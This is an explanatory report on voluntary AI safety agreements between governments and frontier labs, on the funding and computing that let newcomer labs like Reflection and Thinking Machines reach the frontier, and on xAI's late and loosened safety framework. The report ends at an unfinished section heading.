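# New frontier AI companies and the industry's safety agreements

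## Which safety agreements has the AI industry made, and who has signed them?

Since July 2023, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models have publicly promised to test models for dangerous abilities, protect the files that hold a trained model, publish their rules for handling risk and, most recently, hire outside auditors. Governments convened most of the signings, but almost none of the agreements is backed by a statute, and a company that breaks its promises usually faces no set penalty.

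New companies have entered the field with very large sums of money. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and it is now part of his rocket company SpaceX. Ilya Sutskever, formerly chief scientist of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Two former Google DeepMind researchers started Reflection AI the same year, and Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, unveiled Thinking Machines Lab in early 2025. The worry is that a newcomer that has agreed to nothing will overtake established firms that have agreed to be careful, and that those firms will then either lose ground or stop being careful. How justified this worry is depends first on who has agreed to what, and the record is more mixed than the worry implies.

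A *frontier developer* is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 governments signed at a British summit in November 2023, uses nearly the same standard. It defines the frontier as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models" (IT-Online, *World leaders agree to drive responsible AI*, 2023). Because this standard rises as models improve, a company that stops improving its models can cease to be a frontier developer, and a company that did not exist when others made an agreement can be a frontier developer two years later.

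An *incumbent* is a developer that was already at the frontier when a given agreement was made. An *entrant*, or newcomer, is a developer that reached the frontier, or raised money to reach it, after the incumbents had begun making agreements. xAI counts as the earliest entrant. A *voluntary commitment* is a company's public promise that no statute requires and that usually has no penalty of its own for breaking it. Many of these are essentially promises to write and follow a *safety framework*, a published document that states which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published an early example, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published their own.

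*Free-riding* is benefiting from others' restraint without showing the same restraint. If five labs each hold a model back for two months of testing and a sixth does not, the sixth still benefits from the calmer public and regulators that the others' restraint produces, and it also takes customers from them during those two months.

### From the White House to Seoul

On 21 July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) accepted eight commitments that the Biden White House had negotiated with them. They promised to have insiders and outside experts attack their models before release to find dangerous behaviour (known as red-teaming), including biological and cyber risks. They also promised to share what they learned about risks with one another and with governments, protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model),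 and reward outsiders who reported flaws. The other four commitments were to mark AI-made sound and images, publish what their models can and cannot do, research social harms, and build AI for problems such as disease and climate change.

The companies intended to keep the promises until regulation covering mostly the same issues took effect. Most of the promises applied only to models more powerful than any on the market in mid-2023.

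Eight more companies joined that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024. xAI, which had announced its formation nine days before the first signing, did not join in any round.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum five days after the first White House event, as an industry body for safety research and sharing good practice. Its members admit only companies that build and deploy frontier models, show a commitment to their safety and are willing to contribute to the joint work. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and in March 2025 the six firms agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. Unlike a public pledge, an agreement like this gives its members something that outsiders don't get.

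The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, brought in a much wider set of companies. Sixteen signed at the start:

- from the United States: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI
- from elsewhere: Cohere (Canada), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates), Mistral AI (France), Naver and Samsung Electronics (South Korea) and Zhipu AI (China)

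Four more companies (01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia) joined later, bringing the total to twenty. Neither xAI nor Mistral, a French developer founded in the same year as xAI, had joined any earlier agreement.

The Seoul signatories each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework was to set thresholds at which severe risks from a model would be intolerable unless the company could reduce them, and to explain how the company would tell whether a model was getting close. The signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. No other text in the series contains such a demanding promise. Its obvious weakness is that each company sets its own thresholds and can change them. Some signatories also missed the deadline, including xAI, which had only a draft framework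 by then.

### Agreements that involve a regulator or a testing body

The European Commission published the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI on 10 July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, whether or not they sign. A company that signs the code and follows it has a ready way to show that it meets those duties, while a company that declines has to show compliance some other way. By contrast, a company that declines a White House pledge loses nothing except perhaps some goodwill.

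The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Its signatories must keep a safety framework, assess risks before putting a model on the market, and report serious incidents. The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and about twenty smaller or more specialised firms. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI, a newer company, signed only the safety chapter.

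In the United States, the nearest equivalent is a set of testing agreements between individual companies and the government. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Department of Commerce, access to major new models before and after their release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and continued the arrangement. Google, Microsoft and xAI made agreements with it in May 2026.

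A month later, the president ordered a voluntary system for the government to review frontier models before release, apparently because of their cybersecurity risks, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

Each testing agreement is between one company and one agency, so a new company can sign one without asking its rivals. No lab's promise depends on what the others have promised. This avoids some of the problems that arise when a new company enters the industry, but the company can still choose not to join.

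### The Accord of September 2026

The idea for the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Accord) came out of a conversation at a state dinner for China's president in late September 2026, as Stan (2026) recounts in *‘This is a start’* from reporting by Semafor and Politico. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, was sitting next to Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives. Zuckerberg discussed principles with Jensen Huang of Nvidia and circulated a draft before a White House lunch on 29 September, and Huang gathered support among the guests. Donald Trump and six companies signed the Accord that day.

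*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) names the signatories: Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Zuckerberg for Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Huang for Nvidia and Musk for xAI. Stan reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon were at the lunch, but their companies did not sign.

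The title can mislead. "Super intelligence" is simply Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, point out, and an executive order of the same day told federal agencies to adopt it. Most of the one-page text appears in quotation in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Its core is four "layers of controls and audits":

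1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment (roughly, whether it does what its makers intend) during training and deployment, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team with the power to check that those controls work and that someone fixes whatever goes wrong.
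3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board, which oversees the work, receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The signatories also said they would meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and that it may eventually make sense to turn the four steps into law.

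Unlike the Seoul commitments, the Accord provides for a board committee, and it gives companies less discretion over how outsiders check their work. But its substantive commitments are weaker, because none of its four layers sets a threshold or obliges a company to hold a model back. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord also has no common auditor or testing method, so six companies could in principle hire six auditors who measure six different things.

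A former official of CFIUS, the US committee that screens foreign investment for security risks, argues in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that the Accord fails the legal standard for CFIUS mitigation agreements. Those agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In the Accord's key sentence, the signatories "believe" that each company "should" put the four layers in place. A government lawyer would strike both words, the official argues, because nobody can ever show such a statement to be false. The official finds the word "will" only where the companies promise to meet. On this reading, the Accord resembles the Biden commitments of 2023 but is less detailed.

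The six firms do commit to all four layers. In the closing lines, which The Western Journal quotes, the signatories call the controls and audits critical whether or not anyone requires them, and add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". The promise's weakness is that nobody has defined "robust" controls, so a company could meet the letter of the text with quite modest ones.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) found no formal enforcement mechanism in it, and Stan found no penalties or timeline.

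The six signatories agreed to a timeline on 3 December 2026, when they met members of the administration's AI task force. According to the White House statement that Reuters carried, they agreed to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place by 31 December 2026. They committed to having minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have the independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance. The weaker wording is probably deliberate, since a board committee of independent directors is the only layer of oversight that might constrain a founder who controls a company.

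The dates are in a slightly odd order, because an auditor that a company hires by the end of December may wait a month for the minimum standard it is supposed to audit against. Still, these are the first parts of the Accord with dates that outsiders can check.

### The Paris Call and the Dumfries House Principles

Six weeks after the White House lunch, President Emmanuel Macron gathered about fifty heads of government, executives and researchers in Paris and by video. The resulting Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is dated 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) gives the official list of six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Press counts of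 the companies ranged from seven to ten. They may differ only because the reports were written at different times, as the organisers were still updating the list and left it open to new names.

The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, particularly loss of control and misuse for cyber attacks or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to build a public repository for them. They also promised to comply strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise, under those authorities' oversight and with independent third-party evaluation. In summing up the meeting, Macron also mentioned better sharing of warnings after serious incidents. The Élysée's copy of the text, *Paris Call for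 AI safety and security* (2026), includes "verification" among the urgent priorities, but the official Canadian copy does not.

Accepting a national authority's standards and oversight is formally a bigger commitment than any company made in the Accord, but its practical effect depends largely on which authority it is. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI are American, and the United States did not sign, although its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google, Meta and China did not sign either. The companies promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing, Stanciuc writes, but set no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power. The declaration does cite as groundwork the Seoul commitments, which at least oblige each company to set its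 own limits.

The most recent and most general text is a set of ten principles published by the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that brings together leaders from Europe and the United States, on 4 December 2026, when King Charles III received AI executives at Buckingham Palace. The principles grew out of a September meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland. *Carlos III reúne a líderes de la IA al publicarse diez principios* (2026), an article in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, describes all ten. Several concern jobs, education, the environment and a fair division of benefits and burdens. Those relevant to frontier developers say that prudence at the frontier is common sense, so developers must rigorously test capabilities that could do grave or irreversible harm; that those who hold power must answer for how they use it; that people must keep responsibility for decisions such as killing,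 sentencing or refusing medical care; and that AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design. The drafters say they do not mean to prescribe a system of regulation.

It is hard to establish who has agreed to the Dumfries House Principles. The Associated Press reports that representatives of Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic attended the launch, but attending does not mean they signed. *Nvidia, Google и Microsoft согласовали десять принципов развития ИИ*, in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports, citing the BBC, that Nvidia, Google and Microsoft agreed to the text. LBC's *Tech giants agree guiding principles for AI after roundtable with King* mentions only "leading" firms, including Nvidia. No press account gives a full list of signatories, and possibly nobody formally signed.

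### Who is on which list

In the table, "yes" means the company signed, joined or made the agreement, and a dash means the company is not on the list for the date in the left-hand column. The last row is based on the press reports just described.

| Agreement | xAI | Safe Super­intelligence | Thinking Machines | Reflection | Mistral | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | Microsoft | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
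| White House commitments (July 2023 to July 2024) | – | – | – | – | – | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Frontier Model Forum (members in March 2025) | – | – | – | – | – | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Seoul commitments (May 2024 and later additions) | yes | – | – | – | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| EU code of practice (August 2025) | safety chapter only | – | – | – | yes | yes | yes | yes | – | yes | yes |
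| US testing agreements (August 2024 and May 2026) | yes | – | – | – | – | yes | yes | yes | – | yes | – |
| The Accord (29 September 2026) | yes | – | – | – | – | yes | yes | yes | yes | – (attended) | – (attended) |
| Paris Call (9 November 2026) | – | – | – | – | yes | yes | yes | – | – | yes | – |
| Dumfries House Principles (4 December 2026) | – | – | – | – | – | present | present | reported | – | reported | – |

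The signatories differ from one agreement to the next. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies with an entry in every row, and the only two that signed both the Accord and the Paris Call. Google did not sign the Paris Call, and Microsoft did not sign the Accord. Meta refused to sign the EU code and is not part of the testing agreements or the Paris Call. Amazon's latest entry dates from 2025. The Seoul agreement is the only one that xAI, Mistral and all six large incumbents signed.

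xAI has four entries in the table, one of them partial, and Meta and Amazon also have four each, so the signatures don't fit the picture of responsible incumbents and a reckless outsider well. Signing is easy, though, and is weak evidence of how a company then behaves. If the table shows a divide, it is between the companies that existed by 2023 and those that came later. Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines and Reflection have no entries, even for the two texts that companies signed in autumn 2026, when all three had been in business for well over a year.

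Their absence means different things in different rows. Thinking Machines, Reflection and Safe Superintelligence did not exist when the first White House commitments appeared. The Accord was signed about a week after it was discussed at a dinner, by people who had invitations to the White House, so a lab that is missing from it may never have been asked to sign. Absence from the Paris Call and the Seoul commitments is harder to excuse in this way. The Paris organisers explicitly left their list open. Four companies joined the Seoul list late, including Magic, a small start-up that builds coding models, which suggests that small companies could join.

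The Accord's opening principle covers "every company that is training and deploying frontier models", but its promises bind only the six that signed. The Baker Botts lawyers also note that the controls do not appear to apply to the broader industry.

### A broken promise as deception

The labs' voluntary commitments may still be enforceable. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, repeats others' argument that by making their commitments public, the labs have given the FTC grounds to act if they break them. In Cato's view, this adds a means of enforcement to a policy of self-regulation.

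Mondaq's *The FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* describes a legal test with three parts. There must be a representation, omission or practice, it must be likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, and it must be material, meaning it matters to the consumer's decision. Suppose a lab announces that an independent auditor checks its controls, and a hospital buys the lab's model partly for that reason. If no such auditor exists, the announcement plausibly meets all three parts. The FTC has used this reasoning against companies that broke their own privacy policies, beginning with the web host GeoCities in 1998, even though no law required most of them to promise privacy.

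The agency has recently shown some willingness to apply the test to AI. In July 2026 it proposed a policy statement under which a developer that secretly skews its model's answers deceives customers, because they reasonably expect the best answer the system can give. The test covers implied claims and half-truths, and can apply even when only a significant minority of consumers are misled, according to *Caught in the Middle*, a legal commentary in National Law Review. If an unspoken promise of accuracy counts as a representation, a signed promise of outside audits should count more easily. But the July statement is only a proposal, it concerns accuracy, and its main target is state law.

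FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has already opened an investigation of several leading AI companies over potentially unfair or deceptive practices, Baker Botts reports. He is also a vice chair of the White House task force on AI, and it is unclear whether holding both roles makes a case over the Accord more or less likely.

The FTC would not find it easy to win a case. It would have to show that ordinary customers care whether a board committee met in January, and that controls were not "robust", a word with no agreed meaning. The December milestones help, because a company either has an external auditor on 31 December 2026 or it does not. But the public account of those milestones comes from a White House statement, and a defence lawyer would surely ask where the company itself had made the promise to its customers. Cato adds that nobody has said whether a clean audit protects a lab from prosecution,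 or whether the penalty for failure would be a fine or something closer to a ban. That uncertainty leaves the executive a lot of room to punish labs it dislikes.

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under Biden, rejects the whole approach. "Self-regulation efforts by big tech have been a proven failure," she said in an interview reported in ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026), and she called on Congress to act. Her view carries some weight because she has held the enforcement powers in question, although she is judging self-regulation in general and the deception theory is an attempt to repair it.

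A simpler problem with the theory is that it doesn't reach a new lab that never signed, because deception requires a statement and that lab has made none. Cato asks what would happen if a new frontier lab appeared tomorrow and ignored the Accord because it was not a party. Its best answer is that courts might come to treat the four layers as the industry's standard of care and hold every lab to them, which would take years of litigation. Until then, the legal risk falls on companies that made promises, which gives a cautious lawyer at a new lab a reason to advise against signing.

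## How do newcomers reach the frontier so quickly?

To train a frontier model, a new lab needs researchers, computing power, data and money. A founder with a strong reputation can now get all four within months. Turning them into a frontier model takes longer, and most newcomers haven't managed it.

Discovery Loop is a recent example of how quickly a new company can hire staff and raise money. Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, announced in August 2026 that he was leaving to start it with three other Google veterans. By 2 December it had 43 people and had raised $1.2 billion, according to CNA's *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean's AI startup Discovery Loop raises $1.2 billion*. Google's parent company, Alphabet, was among the investors.

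### Researchers, chips and recipes

Most founders of these labs come from established AI companies. California, where many of the companies are based, doesn't enforce contracts that stop an employee from joining or starting a competitor. An employer can still protect its files and trade secrets, but it can't stop former employees from using their general sense of which approaches work and which would waste six months of computing time.

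Investors pay for that experience directly. The venture firm Leonis Capital, whose study appears in Chinese in 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026), compares pricing new labs to auctioning people who leave big companies. With no revenue to judge, investors look at who founded the lab, who is willing to join and how keen other investors are. The last criterion is circular, because a popular funding round becomes a reason to pay more in the next one.

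A lab can build its own data centre or rent space in someone else's. xAI built one in 2024 by installing 100,000 Nvidia chips in a disused factory in Memphis, which it says took 122 days. Reflection AI rents, and its announcements list two deals from the summer of 2026, one with xAI's parent company, SpaceX, for up to $6.3 billion of computing power and one with the cloud company Nebius for $1 billion.

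Reflection's figures for its first model, Beam, give an idea of how much computing a capable model takes. *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company trained Beam on text for just under four weeks with 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. It then spent four weeks on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded, with 10,500 chips. The two runs used about 11 million chip-hours, which would cost about $56 million at an assumed rent of $5 per chip-hour, or roughly 3% of the $2 billion that Reflection had raised a year earlier. The full cost of entry is higher, because a lab also pays for salaries, experiments and failed runs before it knows what to train.

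Nvidia has also invested in several of its own customers:

- It led Reflection's $2 billion round in October 2025, according to Wilson Sonsini (2025), a law firm that advised on the deal.
- In March 2026, Thinking Machines Lab (2026) announced a "significant investment" from Nvidia and a plan to install at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, starting early in 2027. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.
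- In July 2026 it took a stake in Safe Superintelligence, which expects the money to let it expand its computing power tenfold within a year, as Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, reports.
- In September 2026 it was discussing whether to supply about half of a further $5 billion to $6 billion for Thinking Machines, according to a report by The Information that Dina (2026), in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*, relays.

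Nvidia gets part of such an investment back when the lab buys its chips. The investments also win customers from rivals. Safe Superintelligence had relied mainly on Google's chips until the deal, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*. Nvidia gains when many labs compete, so it has a commercial reason to keep it easy for new labs to enter the market. It is one of the six companies that signed the Accord, and it has invested in three labs that didn't. It could in principle make signing a condition of investment.

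Much of the text that models learn from is on the public web, which makes data less of a barrier to newcomers. xAI also had the posts on Musk's social network, X. For the later stages of training, labs increasingly make their own material, so a lab with enough chips can make up for some of the data it lacks. Beam's reinforcement learning produced more than 100 million attempts at tasks. Thinking Machines trained its second model partly on software-generated coding tasks, according to The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters*.

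Methods spread quickly too. NEA's *The AI Neolab Wild West* claims that other labs have replicated every architectural advance of the last three years. One of these is the mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of a model for each word it processes (Reflection's Beam uses 23 billion of its 501 billion parameters at a time). NEA is a venture firm, so it has an interest in arguing that incumbents' leads don't last. But some labs do give their methods away. Reflection published Beam's weights and its recipes for post-training, the stages that follow the initial training on text (Deutscher, 2026, *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*), so the next newcomer can start from Beam.

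### Money before products

Investors call these companies "neolabs", meaning start-ups that put long-term research ahead of products. The Economist counted 29 that had started within two years and raised $23 billion between them, according to Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* Fewer than 35%, or at most ten, had released a commercial product. Only slightly more than half had published any code, often just a research demonstration.

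Other counts are much higher. Radical Ventures' *The Rise of the NeoLab* counts more than 40 labs and $40 billion over three years, and Leonis counts 119 labs and $94.3 billion since 2024. Leonis includes robotics and AI for science, so many of the labs it counts aren't trying to build a general-purpose frontier model. Both firms are investors with an interest in the boom, and Radical co-led Discovery Loop's funding round.

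The table covers xAI and four later American entrants.

| Entrant | Founded | Money raised | Valuation | First model | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | March 2023 | $6bn (May 2024), $6bn (December 2024), $20bn (January 2026), plus debt and other rounds | $24bn (May 2024); about $250bn (February 2026) | Grok, November 2023 | Reached the frontier in 2025; part of SpaceX since February 2026 |
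| Safe Super­intelligence | June 2024 | $7bn to $8bn in all, by press estimates | $32bn (2025) | None | Research only |
| Thinking Machines | February 2025 | $2bn (July 2025); Nvidia stake of unknown size (March 2026); talks on $5bn to $6bn (September 2026) | $12bn (July 2025) | Inkling, 2026 | Second model in November 2026; behind the frontier |
| Reflection | 2024 | $2bn (October 2025); $2.5bn (April 2026) | $8bn (October 2025); $25bn (April 2026) | Beam, October 2026 | Competitive with some open models; behind the frontier |
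| Discovery Loop | August 2026 | $1.2bn (December 2026) | About $10bn sought | None | Sharing early results with a few companies |

Some of these figures are uncertain. Neither Nvidia nor Safe Superintelligence has disclosed the size of Nvidia's stake. The Economist puts it at $5 billion out of a total of $8 billion raised, while the data firm PitchBook puts the total at more than $7 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). The Economist's total is consistent with the $3 billion that the lab had raised before Nvidia's investment, according to Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors*. Discovery Loop's valuation is the one it was seeking in September, according to 新浪科技.

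In October 2026, The Straits Times' *Nvidia-backed start-up Reflection unveils open AI model to rival China offerings* (2026) and The Daily Upside's *Reflection Wants to Deliver America’s Most Powerful Open-Weight AI* both still mentioned funding talks at a $25 billion valuation. They seem to be out of date, because Reflection's list of announcements includes an April CNBC interview in which its chief executive confirmed that the round had closed at $25 billion, not counting the new money.

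### xAI's pace and the pace of agreements

Musk incorporated xAI in March 2023 and announced it on 12 July. The company released its first model that November and Grok 3 on 17 February 2025. An early version of Grok 3 took first place on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. OpenAI staff complained that xAI's own charts left out a setting in which OpenAI's model did better, so it is safer to say that Grok 3 matched the incumbents than that it beat them. If matching them counts as reaching the frontier, xAI got there 19 months after its announcement, or 23 months after its incorporation.

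The duties behind the EU's code of practice took about as long to become enforceable as xAI took to match the incumbents. Drafting of the code began with a meeting on 30 September 2024 and took a little over nine months, but the AI Act gave the Commission power to enforce the duties only from August 2026, 22 months after that meeting. A lab that was announced on the day drafting began and moved at xAI's pace would have matched the incumbents about three months before the Commission could fine anyone.

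Other agreements moved faster. The Seoul signatories had nine months to publish their safety frameworks, and the Accord's last milestone falls four months after its signing. The Accord was quick partly because it left the hard details until later.

So a newcomer won't necessarily reach the frontier before an agreement can be negotiated. The harder problem is that an agreement should last for years, but its list of members can be out of date in less than two. xAI is also an extreme case, since few founders have Musk's money or access to another company's data.

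### Entrants that have not arrived

Of the five companies in the table, only xAI has clearly matched the incumbents. By Reflection's own figures, its model Beam scores 80.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of tasks done through a computer's command line, against 88.3 for Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026) reports that Meta's latest open model also trails the best Chinese models on this test, so a large budget doesn't guarantee success. Thinking Machines' second model, Inkling 2 Small, scored 31 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score from several tests, well below the leading models. Safe Superintelligence has released no notable model or paper in two and a half years.

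The strongest newcomers after xAI may be Chinese. Moonshot and DeepSeek were both founded in 2023, and neither is among the twenty Seoul signatories. Moonshot recently raised money at a $50 billion valuation, and in October 2026 DeepSeek was close to raising at least $12 billion, according to The Daily Upside.

Some neolabs are trying to replace today's methods and may never build a frontier model if their ideas fail. AMI Labs, backed by the former Meta scientist Yann LeCun, raised about $1 billion in March 2026 to work on systems that understand the physical world. Ámbito's *Neolabs* reports that Flapping Airplanes, which still sells nothing, raised $1 billion to find ways of training models with less data and computing power.

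Larger companies have absorbed other labs, sometimes by hiring the staff without buying the company. Microsoft did this in March 2024 with Inflection, one of the seven original White House signatories. Amazon hired the founders of Adept that June, and Google hired those of Character.AI in August. According to NEA, the German software company SAP committed more than €1 billion in May 2026 to acquiring Prior Labs, a specialist in models for tables of data. Individual researchers also move back to larger companies. Daniel Gross, co-founder and chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, left for Meta in 2025, and two of Thinking Machines' co-founders returned to OpenAI in January 2026.

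### How early money changes incentives

Investors who buy into a lab at a $25 billion valuation hope it will be worth several times as much. That is unlikely if the lab stays a year behind the incumbents, so they expect it to catch up.

The computing contracts add to the pressure. Reflection has agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month and has raised about $4.6 billion in total, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch, which concludes that Reflection will have to keep raising large sums. If Reflection held a model back for two months of safety tests, it would owe SpaceX $300 million for that period. It could use the chips for other work in the meantime, but the release that might bring in customers or attract investors would come two months later.

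Leonis compares AI labs to biotech companies, whose investors also fund years of research before there is a product. A biotech company's value changes as its drug passes through clinical trials, with regulators and agreed measures of success at each stage. The first trial mainly tests safety, so passing it can make the company more valuable. AI labs have no such stages. A stronger model or a famous recruit raises a lab's valuation, but a careful risk assessment probably adds very little to it.

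A young lab also has less to lose. An incumbent that causes a scandal can lose billions in revenue from banks, hospitals and governments. A lab with few customers mainly risks its founders' reputations and its investors' money, and it has good reason to take that risk if it will fail anyway without catching up. This applies less to xAI now that it belongs to a much larger company with government contracts.

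Early money arguably has the opposite effect, because a lab whose investors don't expect revenue has no product launch to rush. In a November 2025 podcast, Ilya Sutskever said he had some promising ideas he wanted to investigate, but he didn't promise a breakthrough, a product or revenue, Mint reports. Investors had already given him $3 billion. His company's straight-shot strategy of building superintelligence without first selling lesser products depends on investors being this patient. The company says it intends to keep safety ahead of capabilities.

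But investors who are willing to wait for revenue may still want quick progress. SiliconANGLE reports that Nvidia invested in Safe Superintelligence after seeing its secret research, and that the money is for scaling up that research. Investors can also become less willing to wait for revenue as computing costs grow. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit that said it was free from the need to make a financial return, but in 2019 it created a for-profit arm to raise money for computing power and staff.

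## What has xAI done with the commitments it signed?

xAI has signed more safety agreements than any other newcomer, and of the American entrants it is the only one that has clearly reached the frontier. Its record is therefore the best evidence there is of how an entrant treats its promises. The company has published most of the documents it promised, often late. Those documents have become more detailed since 2025, but the current safety framework no longer contains the only two numbers that outsiders could have held the company to.

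### A draft, a missed date and a late report

When xAI signed the Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024, it promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. By then it had only a draft "risk management framework", dated 10 February 2025, the day the summit opened (xAI, *RMF Draft*, 2025). The draft covered only models that xAI had not yet begun to develop, and xAI promised an update within three months.

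The draft covered only future models, so it didn't apply to Grok 3, which came out a week later, or to Grok 4, the next major model. Both had begun training before the draft was published. In a later disclosure about training data, xAI gave September 2024 as the approximate start for both.

The draft also set no actual thresholds. One of its tests was the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which asks practical questions about laboratory work with viruses. The 20 February version of xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025) gives the limit for this test as "X%", with 15% as an example, and lists the average score of expert virologists as 22.1%. xAI wrote that it would choose the tests and set the limits later.

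xAI's deadline, three months after the first draft, was 10 May 2025. On 13 May, Wiggers (2025) reported in *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA* that xAI had missed it, which the watchdog group The Midas Project had already pointed out. Even if the three months are counted from the second version of the draft, the final framework was three months late.

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July without a safety report. Fortune (2025) noted that the company had committed itself at Seoul to being open about its models' capabilities and risk assessments. xAI didn't answer the magazine's questions about whether a report existed. It published xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) on 20 August, 42 days after the release. (A model card describes a model and the results of its tests.) The finished framework from xAI (2025) has the same date.

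On 31 July, between the release and the card, xAI announced that it would sign the safety and security chapter of the EU code but not the other two chapters. It called the copyright rules an overreach.

*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, posted on the forum LessWrong two weeks after the August framework came out, argues that the framework reduces risk very little and suggests that xAI isn't thinking seriously about catastrophes.

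### Did the promises survive the merger?

SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February 2026, according to a copy of xAI's news page on Longterm Wiki. Musk said in May that xAI would stop being a separate company and become SpaceXAI, as CNA's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5 model for coding, agentic tasks* reports.

If a statute places duties on whoever develops a model, a buyer must meet them. But voluntary commitments usually aren't contracts or debts, so a buyer doesn't legally inherit them, and whether they continue depends on what the buyer does.

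The company that made the promises still seems to exist. A footnote in SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) says that SpaceXAI is a trading name of XAI LLC. An EU filing from August, SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), names the provider as SpacexAI LLC, so the company may have changed its legal name. Neither document suggests that it has been replaced by a new firm not bound by those promises. The company also made its testing agreement with the US government three months after the acquisition, issued a new framework in June, and signed the Accord in September.

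The Seoul commitments are harder to apply to the rest of SpaceX, which never signed them. In June 2026, SpaceX agreed to buy the start-up behind Cursor, a coding tool, for $60 billion. The start-up helped train Grok 4.5. xAI's framework covers xAI's own frontier models, so it would not clearly apply to one that the start-up trained by itself.

The merger may also have strengthened one check on the company. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) notes that Grok 4.5 was the company's first model since SpaceX went public. A listed company that misleads investors about its safety practices can face claims under securities law, a route more familiar to lawyers than the consumer deception theory.

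### The current framework

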